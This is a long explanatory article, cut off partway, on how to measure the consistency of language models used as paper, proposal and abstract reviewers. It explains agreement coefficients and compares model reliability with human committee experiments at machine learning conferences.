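# Test-retest and inter-rater reliability of language models used as document reviewers

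## Language models as document reviewers and what consistency means

A document reviewer reads a document and gives it a score, a label or a decision. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now do this work alongside people in science, education, medicine and law. The companies that sell these models, and some of their users, say that the models judge more consistently than human reviewers. Psychologists have studied the consistency of human examiners for over a century and distinguish several kinds of it. A given model may be more consistent than human reviewers in some of these ways but not in others.

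### Where models review documents

Scientists who referee for a journal or conference judge whether a paper deserves publication, usually giving a numerical rating and a written justification. Grant reviewers score proposals, and the funder supports them in rank order until the money runs out. Essay raters mark student writing against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In medicine, researchers conducting a systematic review (a study that gathers all the evidence on one question) screen thousands of abstracts to find the few relevant studies, then rate each study for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or conduct that could push its result in one direction. In a lawsuit, the parties must hand over relevant documents, so reviewers mark which emails and files answer the other side's request and which ones legal privilege protects. Tredennick, who heads a company that sells AI review, estimates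 in the opinion piece *Five Reasons Why Your Best Document Reviewer Isn’t Human Anymore* that a million documents might occupy three hundred people for months.

The largest public trial of language models as document reviewers took place in peer review at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labeled AI review, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. All the reviews were generated in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper. In a voluntary survey of authors and committee members, 53.9% of respondents judged the AI reviews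 useful and 20.2% did not.

This is good evidence that conferences use AI reviewers but weak evidence about how consistent those reviewers are. The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers and contained no scores or recommendations, which AAAI also excludes from the AI reviews for its 2027 conference. Consistency and objectivity were among the five most common kinds of praise in the survey's written comments. But each paper had only one AI review, so respondents had no second AI review of the same paper to compare it with.

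Some reviewers also use language models in peer review when the rules forbid it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík et al., 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, in which some reviewers were banned from using language models. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of these reviewers said they had used one anyway.

### How a model produces a score

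A user gives the model the document and a prompt with instructions for judging it. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six models fill in a review form for 150 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference. The form had four levels each for soundness, presentation and contribution, and six levels for the overall rating, from strong reject (0) to strong accept (10) in steps of two. The language models among the six worked in two settings, filling in the form directly in one and first writing a review with strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors in the other.

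A language model produces a rating the same way it produces any other word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every word that could come next; software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "weak accept" (6) and 0.3 to "borderline reject" (4). If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, two runs match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, even though the paper, the prompt and the model are the same. When the model writes a review before the rating, random word choices in the review can also affect the rating. For example, if a review happens to open with a complaint about weak experiments, that complaint influences all the text that follows, including the rating.

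The amount of chance depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, which here would be "weak accept", though in practice some variation remains for technical reasons. A user can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, so that a second run repeats the first. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the result "fixed randomness". The repeated answer is still a single draw, and in the example it could be the one with a 30% chance.

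Leysen and colleagues left the temperature at each model's default and ran every review twice. Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the possible answers instead of writing text, changed its most likely rating in 5% of cases. The language models changed theirs in 6% to 38%, depending on the model and the setting. The average gap between two runs was under one point for every model, so most changes were to a neighboring level. Some of these changes would still affect which papers are accepted at a venue that uses a rating cutoff.

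### True score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of measurement in psychology, splits every observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average that this reviewer would give this document over endless independent repetitions under the same conditions. E is the error, one occasion's score minus that average. In the example above, the true score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. A run that returns 6 has an error of +0.6, a run that returns 4 has an error of −1.4, and over many runs the errors average out to zero. The word "true" is misleading, since a reviewer who badly misjudges a paper in the same way every time still has a true score for it.

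Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between documents:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Reliability therefore depends on the documents as well as the reviewer. Suppose every paper in a pile has the same error variance as the 6-or-4 paper, 0.84. If the pile mixes strong and weak papers, so that their true scores have a variance of 4, reliability is 4 / 4.84, or about 0.83. If the papers are of similar quality and their true scores have a variance of only 0.5, the same reviewer has a reliability of 0.5 / 1.34, or about 0.37.

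We can't observe T directly, but we can estimate the ratio from scores on two occasions. If the two scores are T + E₁ and T + E₂, and the errors have equal variance and are unrelated to each other and to T, then the scores share only T and their covariance is var(T). Dividing by var(X) gives their correlation, which equals the reliability. With people, the errors may be related, because someone who rereads a paper after a week may remember the first score and repeat it. A model that starts afresh has no such memory and is easy to rerun. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty put each question to their model judges 100 times, varying only the seed.

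### One paper, three scores

Suppose reviewer A gives a paper a 6 the first time and an 8 the second, and reviewer B gives it a 4. The table shows invented scores for this paper and four others, and adds a reviewer C who gives every paper a 6.

| Paper | A, first time | A, second time | B | C, first time | C, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
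| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Test-retest reliability is how consistently a reviewer judges the same documents on two occasions. Paper 1 alone shows only a two-point gap. A reliability coefficient needs several papers because it compares the noise in the scores with the differences between papers. Reviewer A gives three of the five papers exactly the same score both times, and the correlation between A's two columns is 0.85.

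Which of two AI judges is more consistent can depend on whether one compares their answers on individual rubric items or their overall grades. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges each graded the same 52 AI-written research submissions four times against a detailed rubric. On the rubric items specific to each research problem, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer all four times in 94.9% of cases, compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude was less consistent on the overall grade, giving 57.7% of submissions the same grade every time, compared with 86.5% for GPT. A submission had to pass every item to meet a condition, so a change in one answer could change the verdict, and Claude's inconsistent answers were more often on items that decided the verdict.

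Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different reviewers give the same documents the same judgments. B scores every paper two points lower than A did the first time, so the two columns correlate perfectly even though no paper gets the same score from both. This doesn't affect a conference that only ranks B's papers against each other, but a conference that accepts everything rated 6 or above will accept paper 1 if A reviews it and reject it if B does. The coefficients for measuring agreement between reviewers, covered in the next section, differ in whether they count such a steady difference in severity as disagreement.

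Internal consistency is the degree to which the parts of a single judgment vary together. If A's marks for soundness, presentation and contribution rise and fall together across papers, they plausibly reflect one underlying opinion, and adding them up makes sense. Low internal consistency is not necessarily a fault, since a paper can be clearly written but unimportant. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use the term differently. They treat repeated runs of a model as the items of a test, which is a form of retesting.

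Validity is how far a judgment measures what it is meant to measure, and the table does not show it. Paper 1 might contain a fatal error and deserve a 0, but finding out requires a standard from outside the scores. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists who had set the research problems to assess some of the submissions. The automated grades matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a submission had met its goal. On scientific quality and impact, they matched only about 69% of the criticisms that the rubric covered. This fits the view of the computer scientist James Zou, who says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI reviewers are strongest on checkable inconsistencies and weaker on novelty and significance. A model's validity therefore varies with the question on the review form.

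### The reviewer who always gives a 6

Reviewer C gives every paper the same score every time, so its scores are perfectly repeatable but don't help an editor decide which paper to publish. C's reliability is undefined because its scores have no variance, which makes the reliability ratio 0/0. Many studies of AI reviewers report simple percentage agreement, which would be 100% for C and would not reveal the problem.

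Real models come close to this. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's repeated verdicts on whether the work was both honest and complete matched for 100% of submissions, but they point out that it failed every submission on that test. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for every article, while another did so for 17.5%. When each manuscript contained a planted methodological or statistical flaw, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. A verdict that never changes cannot distinguish the flawed version of an article from the published one.

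Jev's 5% in the ICLR experiment should be read with the same caution, because a reviewer that uses only the top of the scale has little room to give inconsistent ratings. Leysen and colleagues found that Jev rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, at a conference that had accepted about 27% of its submissions the year before. Jev's ratings did differ somewhat from paper to paper, so it was not a reviewer C.

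### More consistent than people in which sense?

Much of the confusion comes from comparing a model's agreement with itself to people's agreement with each other. *DeepInstructor* (2026) tabulates 112,001 pairs of human ICLR reviewers who rated the same paper. Of these pairs, 33.9% gave identical scores and 19.7% were four or more points apart. The models in the ICLR experiment gave identical ratings on two runs in 62% to 95% of cases. These figures can't be compared directly with the human ones, because a rerun corresponds to one person scoring the same paper twice without remembering the first score. Pairs of human reviewers should be compared with pairs of different models, for which Leysen and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, where 1 would mean that both models put the papers in the same order.

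Vendors often use "consistency" in another sense, to mean applying the same standard across a large set of documents. Tredennick argues that people tire over a long day, while an AI reviewer treats the millionth document exactly as it treated the first. A model could do this and still give a different answer when rerun on any borderline document.

"More consistent than people" can therefore mean that a model repeats its own judgments better than a person does, that different models agree better than different people do, or that a model's standard drifts less than a person's. Each claim needs its own comparison with human reviewers, using the same documents and the same measure of agreement. None of these comparisons measures whether the judgments are correct.

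## Agreement coefficients and what each leaves out

The same ratings can give very different figures depending on the agreement coefficient. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan et al., 2025) compared several language models with human experts on legal search results rated from 1 to 4. GPT-4o gave the same rating as the humans in 56% of cases, but its agreement with them was 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha and 0.78 on a version of Gwet's AC2. The ranking of models also depended on the coefficient. Prometheus 2 (8x7B) scored higher than LLaMA 2 on alpha (0.43 to 0.32) but lower on rank correlation (0.53 to 0.68). To interpret such figures, readers need to know what each coefficient counts as disagreement and how much agreement it attributes to chance.

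### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, p_a, is the share of documents that two reviewers put in the same category. It works with any set of categories, but it does not correct for agreement by chance. Suppose two reviewers screen 1,000 abstracts for a systematic review. Each includes 50, and they have 25 of those in common.

| | Second reviewer includes | Second reviewer excludes | Total |
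|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer includes | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| First reviewer excludes | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 abstracts, or 95%, but 925 of those are joint exclusions. If both had picked their 50 abstracts by lottery, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%, because 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement, p_e, and divides by the most that was left to gain:

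κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47, so the reviewers achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each instead includes 500 abstracts and they still agree on 95%, expected agreement falls to 0.5 and κ rises to 0.90. A later section describes the same gap between raw agreement and κ across 21 model judges.

Kappa suits two reviewers sorting documents into unordered categories, such as include/exclude or research fields. On an ordered scale, it ignores how far apart the two scores are, so a 6 and an 8 count the same as a 0 and a 10.

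### Partial credit for near misses

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version of the coefficient for disagreements of different sizes. It can be written as

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij

where o_ij is the share of documents that one reviewer puts in category i and the other in category j, e_ij is the share expected from their base rates, and w_ij is the penalty for that combination. A match costs nothing. Linear weights charge for the number of steps between the two categories, and quadratic weights charge for its square, so that a gap of three steps costs nine times as much as a gap of one.

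The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analyzed the work of two neurologists who had sorted the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the patients, and 64 of their 85 disagreements were between neighboring classes. Calculated from the table of their diagnoses, κ is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports which weights it used.

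Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of reviewers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between scores that different reviewers gave the same document. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data set, regardless of document. If scores for the same document are as far apart, on average, as scores picked at random, α is 0.

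Krippendorff's α measures the difference between two ratings according to the type of scale. For unordered categories, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For ranks, it grows with the number of ratings that lie between the two, and for numerical scores, it is the gap between them. In Krippendorff's example, four observers rate 12 items, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. The same ratings give an α of 0.743 when treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as numerical scores.

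α can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, because it uses every pair of scores that a document does have. It therefore suits a conference, where each paper has its own small set of reviewers. In the screening example α is 0.47, the same as κ. The two differ slightly when one reviewer includes more documents than the other, because κ calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own inclusion rate, while α pools the reviewers' ratings.

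### The dispute over rare categories

It is disputed whether κ should be as low as 0.47 for two reviewers who agree on 95% of documents. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that κ overstates chance agreement when one category is rare, because it treats every rating as a possible guess. In Gwet's model, reviewers guess only on documents they are unsure about, and each guess is equally likely to be either of the two categories. Two reviewers can therefore agree by chance only on documents where at least one of them guesses, and they have a 50% chance of agreeing on each of those.

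Nobody can observe which ratings were guesses. Gwet approximates their share by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two reviewers' base rates. This equals 1 when the ratings split evenly and approaches 0 when almost all of them fall in one category. Half of it is the chance term in a new coefficient, AC1:

AC1 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = 2π(1 − π)

For q unordered categories, p_e is the sum of π_k(1 − π_k) over the categories, divided by q − 1. AC2 adds weights for ordered scales. In the screening example, p_e is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.855 / 0.905, or about 0.94. With 500 inclusions each, AC1 and κ are both 0.90, so the dispute over which coefficient to use matters only for lopsided data.

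In Gwet's main example, two raters classified 125 people. They agreed that 118 were positive and disagreed about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94, but κ is slightly below zero, which Gwet considers absurd. Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of cases were positive and each rater guessed 5% of the time. On average, κ was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

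A related argument for AC1 is that κ can change when the reviewers' skill does not. If two reviewers each judge 97.4% of documents correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 95% of the documents, whatever share is relevant. By Gwet's formulas, their κ is 0.90 if half the documents are relevant and 0.63 if 5% are.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reject this reasoning. They note that 2π(1 − π) is how often two independent reviewers with base rate π would *disagree*. As a category gets rarer, high agreement becomes easier to reach by chance, but AC1 for a given level of agreement goes up. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and never say no to the same one. The raters agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible with those base rates, yet their AC1 is 0.76, while their κ is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also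 don't accept the simulations as evidence, because the "true" reliability in them comes from Gwet's own model of guessing.

In the screening example, the second reviewer included half of the abstracts that the first reviewer included. If that reviewer is replaced with one that excludes all 1,000 abstracts, agreement with the first reviewer stays at 95%. κ falls from 0.47 to 0, but AC1 rises slightly, from 0.945 to 0.947, even though the new reviewer finds none of the abstracts the first reviewer included.

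For a systematic review, which aims to find the few relevant studies, κ is therefore the more informative of the two. Even the drop from 0.90 to 0.63 reflects a real problem, because the same error rate affects a small category far more than a large one. When only 5% of abstracts are relevant, each reviewer with 97.4% accuracy includes about 73 abstracts per thousand, and about 24 of those are mistakes.

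Much of the disagreement over κ and AC1 is about what reviewers do when they are unsure. If they guess at random, with either answer equally likely, Gwet's correction is about right. But a person or a model might answer "exclude" whenever in doubt, and two such reviewers would often agree without having told the abstracts apart. AC1 counts that agreement as reliability, while κ attributes it to chance.

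A simple remedy is to report agreement separately for each category. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* describes plans to do this for yes-or-no ratings of journal policies. Agreement on inclusions is twice the number of joint inclusions divided by the two reviewers' combined total of inclusions, which gives 50 / 100, or 50%. For exclusions it is 1,850 / 1,900, or 97%. These two figures show where the reviewers agree and don't depend on any theory of guessing. The same dispute affects ratings of bias in medical trials, which a later section covers.

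### Severity and the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variance in scores into a part for differences between documents, a part for differences in severity between reviewers, and a residual for everything else. The two main forms differ in whether severity counts as error:

ICC (consistency) = var(documents) / (var(documents) + var(residual))

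ICC (absolute agreement) = var(documents) / (var(documents) + var(reviewers) + var(residual))

Researchers estimate these from an analysis of variance. For n documents and k reviewers, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the absolute form as

(MS_D − MS_E) / (MS_D + (k − 1) MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

The mean squares MS_D, MS_R and MS_E measure the variation between documents, between reviewers and in the residual. Leaving out the last term of the denominator gives the consistency form.

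Reviewer B from the previous section always scores two points below reviewer A. The table shows their scores for the five papers from that section, which vary widely in quality, and for five invented papers that are all of similar quality.

| Papers | A's scores | B's scores | Correlation | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 6, 2, 4, 8, 8 | 4, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
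| Similar | 6, 6, 6, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

For the varied papers, MS_D is 13.6, MS_R is 10 and MS_E is 0, so the absolute ICC is 13.6 / (13.6 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.77. The correlation and the consistency ICC are perfect in both rows. Krippendorff's α for numerical scores does count the two-point gap, and is 0.72 for the varied papers and 0.08 for the similar ones. It is lower than the absolute ICC because it ignores who gave which score, and so treats B's consistently harsher scoring as random scatter.

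*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC instead of choosing one in advance. If the consistency form is clearly higher, as it is here, the reviewers differ in severity. Readers can't check for this difference when a study reports only a correlation or only Cronbach's alpha. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, is the consistency ICC for the average of several reviewers, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out.

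The ICC for an average of several reviewers is higher than the ICC for a single reviewer if the reviewers agree somewhat but not perfectly. Averaging k reviewers divides the reviewer and residual variance by k, so six reviewers with a single-score ICC of 0.50 have an ICC of 0.86 as a panel. The ICC for a panel of models should therefore not be compared with the ICC for a single human. The ICC also does not separate the sources of residual variance, which include random variation between runs and a reviewer's particular dislike of one paper. Generalizability theory, covered in a later section, separates these components.

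### Range restriction

The absolute ICC in the table halves from 0.77 to 0.38 although only the papers change and the reviewers behave identically in both rows. Psychologists call this range restriction. When the documents differ less, the same amount of disagreement makes up a larger share of the total variance, which lowers the coefficient. The single reviewer's reliability in the previous section fell from 0.83 to 0.37 for the same reason when the papers were similar in quality.

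κ falls for rare categories for much the same reason. If 5% of abstracts are relevant, the abstracts hardly vary on the question that matters, since nearly all of them are irrelevant. Landis and Koch note that κ is directly analogous to the ICC, and both compare disagreement with the variation available.

Li and colleagues asked six language models and twelve graduate students to rate 150 items from six benchmarks on a scale of 0 to 5. The models' average differed from the humans' average by 10.2% of the scale for pairs of sentences rated for similarity and by 10.0% for summaries rated for quality. The ICC between the two averages was 0.91 for the sentence pairs but 0.58 for the summaries, probably because the summaries differed less in quality than the sentence pairs did in similarity, so a gap of about the same size lowered the ICC more.

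Pooling different kinds of material has the opposite effect and raises the coefficient. The panel of models had an ICC of 0.944 across all six benchmarks together, but 0.573 on the summaries and 0.632 on open-ended answers. Range restriction probably doesn't fully explain these lower figures, because the human panel reached 0.930 and 0.899 on the same two benchmarks, so people could tell the items apart well enough. The pooled figure doesn't show that the models agreed less on these subjective tasks than on the others.

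A reliability coefficient for an AI reviewer can be compared with one for human reviewers only if both come from the same or equally varied documents. A conference that tests its reviewers on all submissions, including hopeless papers, will get a higher coefficient than one that tests them only on borderline papers, where their scores matter most. It helps to report the typical scoring error in points as well, because that error does not depend directly on how much the documents vary.

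### A perfect judge with a reliability of 0.52

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much a coefficient that seems to describe the model can depend on the documents. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Zhu often replaced a missing claim with a sentence on the same topic but with different content. Because Zhu had constructed the answers, the correct verdict on every claim, called the gold label, was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present and produced usable verdicts for 180 answers.

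Zhu computed the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

K is the number of checklist items, p_j is the share of answers credited with item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others. It needs only one run and no gold labels, so it is tempting to use when a model's verdicts are already available.

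KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold labels. A judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same as Haiku, so the low figure doesn't show that Haiku was unreliable. It is low because Zhu picked the claims in each answer at random, so the presence of one claim barely helps predict the presence of another.

Haiku was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. These rates give a κ of about 0.90 between Haiku and the gold labels.

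The near-perfect match between the two KR-20 figures is partly luck. Errors scattered at random at Haiku's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. But Haiku's errors clustered, with 46 of the 85 falling on three questions, and repeated errors within an answer can raise KR-20. The sample is also small for this comparison, since the 180 answers cover only 13 questions. The 95% interval for the difference between the two figures runs from −0.073 to +0.074.

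The simulations give stronger evidence. Zhu generated new sets of answers and varied how much they differed in quality. At a spread of 0, every answer had the same chance of containing each claim. At a spread of 0.8, that chance ranged from 10% to 90%. The table shows the average KR-20 for judges with different error rates.

| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
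|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At Haiku's error rate, the coefficient can range from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the answers being judged. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate can get almost the same coefficient, 0.45 and 0.46, if the second judges more varied answers.

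Zhu found similar problems with two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions. A dependability index, Φ(λ), compares squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a decision would match the one based on all possible checklist items. With a pass mark of five claims, Haiku made the correct decision for 92.8% of answers, but Φ(λ) was 0.60 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81. On the gold labels they were 0.54 and 0.78, although decisions based on those labels are correct by definition. Both statistics count the choice of checklist items as a source of error, which is reasonable for an exam board but irrelevant to whether the model applied this checklist correctly.

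Zhu proposes computing every coefficient a second time on the gold labels. If the two values are close, the coefficient reveals little about the model. This check requires gold labels, and few conferences or funders have anything like them for the quality of a paper. Anyone who has them can also measure the model's errors directly, which Zhu recommends doing as well.

The experiment is narrow. One model judged each answer once, and the answers repeated the checklist sentences word for word, so the task was closer to matching sentences than to reviewing a paper. Counting all the unusable verdicts as errors would raise the error rate to 18.3%. None of this affects the main argument, which follows from the formula. KR-20 has no term for the judge, because only one judge took part under one prompt.

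A second run with the same prompt would not fully solve this. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the model gave identical scores on both runs, which produced a coefficient of 1.000, but a bad judge that repeated its scores would have received the same coefficient. Zhu suggests rewording the instructions instead and measuring how much the scores change. Any reliability ratio will still depend on how varied the answers are.

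### Where "substantial" and 0.8 come from

Many studies describe their coefficients in words, most commonly using the scale from Landis and Koch, who called a κ of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They introduced these labels to discuss agreement between two neurologists and did not justify the cutoffs, which they called "clearly arbitrary". The popular threshold of 0.8 is the top of their "substantial" range and also a customary minimum for Krippendorff's α in content analysis.

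Researchers use competing scales to interpret the ICC. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fractures, uses the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's scale, on which 0.75 or more is "excellent". *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* (2026) uses Koo and Li's, on which only values above 0.90 are "excellent". On the varied papers, reviewers A and B never give the same score, but their absolute agreement is still "excellent" on Cicchetti's scale.

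The labels cause more confusion when researchers move them from one coefficient to another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied Landis and Koch's scale to both coefficients for the same diagnoses of a personality disorder. A κ of 0.565 counted as "moderate" and an AC1 of 0.757 as "substantial". In the screening example, the label would change from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object to this practice in particular, because Landis and Koch devised the scale for κ, and AC1 is usually higher.

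Researchers can also end up judging a model by a threshold. Zhu criticizes Choi and colleagues, who tested model judges with varied prompts, for treating any model that scores under 0.7 as basically unfit for judging. A fixed threshold doesn't account for how much the judged texts differ in quality, which also affects the score. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, takes the more sensible view that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment.

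## How consistently people judge papers and proposals

The best evidence on how consistently people judge scientific papers comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and 2021 its organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. Both times the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers.

### Two committees, the same papers

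Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report on the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's program chairs. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for two committees to review separately. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and help decide on it, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. At least three reviewers from each committee read each paper, and its authors answered each set of reviews separately. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

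Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each of 882 papers, then split these people at random into two committees. Each committee reviewed its own copy of the paper without knowing that a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%.

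The disagreement looks worse when only accepted papers are counted. One committee rejected 49.4% of the papers that the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. NeurIPS has grown since then and accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (NeurIPS, 2025). If the 2021 rate still held, a second committee would have rejected about 2,700 of them. Rejections were more consistent. One committee accepted 17.5% of the papers that the other rejected in 2014, and 14.9% in 2021.

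Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that readers of both papers can easily mix up two identical figures. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other also accepted 50.6% in 2014 but rejected 50.6% in 2021.

### From disagreement to kappa

To convert these results to κ, we need the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers at random. The first accepts a paper and the second rejects it with probability a(1 − a), and the reverse is equally likely, so chance disagreement is 2a(1 − a). If the observed disagreement is d, then

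κ = 1 − d / (2a(1 − a))

In 2021 the two committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average. At that rate, the disagreement expected by chance was 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351. The observed disagreement was 0.230, so κ = 1 − 0.230 / 0.351 = 0.34.

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
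| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| κ | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The last column leaves out 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The chairs counted these as agreement, since authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews. Huang removes them because no committee decided on them.

The result depends on the acceptance rate used in the calculation. With the conference's overall rate of 25.6% and the same 23.0% disagreement, κ would rise to 0.40. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the rate for duplicated papers was lower because some authors put less effort into defending one copy. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher score. The conference eventually accepted only two of these papers, so this behavior can explain very few of the 203 disagreements.

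Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated how the results would change if the conference were more or less selective. They report the "relative improvement" over random decisions, which is the same as κ. If the committees had also accepted the rejected papers that area chairs marked as candidates for an upgrade, the acceptance rate would have been 34.4% and κ would have stayed about the same. If they had accepted only the papers they chose for talks and special mention, the two committees would have picked 29 and 25 papers, with 3 in common. They would have disagreed on only 5.4% of all papers, but κ would have been 0.08, which means their choice of the very best papers was close to random.

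The committees also rarely agreed on which papers raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. They agreed on more than 95% of all papers because neither flagged most of them, but κ was only 0.11.

The two experiments don't support the common complaint that reviewing has become more random as conferences have grown, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change. Huang simulated pairs of committees from nine years of public ICLR scores and also found no clear trend.

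### Single reviewers agree less than committees

As the previous section explained, an average of several reviewers' scores is usually more reliable than one person's score. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021. If ρ is the correlation between two single reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between two averages of k reviewers each:

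r = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Huang used this formula in reverse to estimate how reliable a single reviewer was in 2021. The estimate is 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, which public data suggest was the usual number, and 0.32 if each had three. The same calculation for 2014, with three reviewers, gives 0.29.

Published correlations appear to conflict mostly because some compare average scores and others compare individual reviewers' scores. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites both kinds, with a correlation of 0.55 between averages from a 2014 conference and one of 0.14 between individuals from a more recent conference. The chairs had also adjusted the 2014 scores for each reviewer's severity, but this made much less difference.

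Cortes and Lawrence's calibration model shows how much. It splits reviewer j's score for paper i into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

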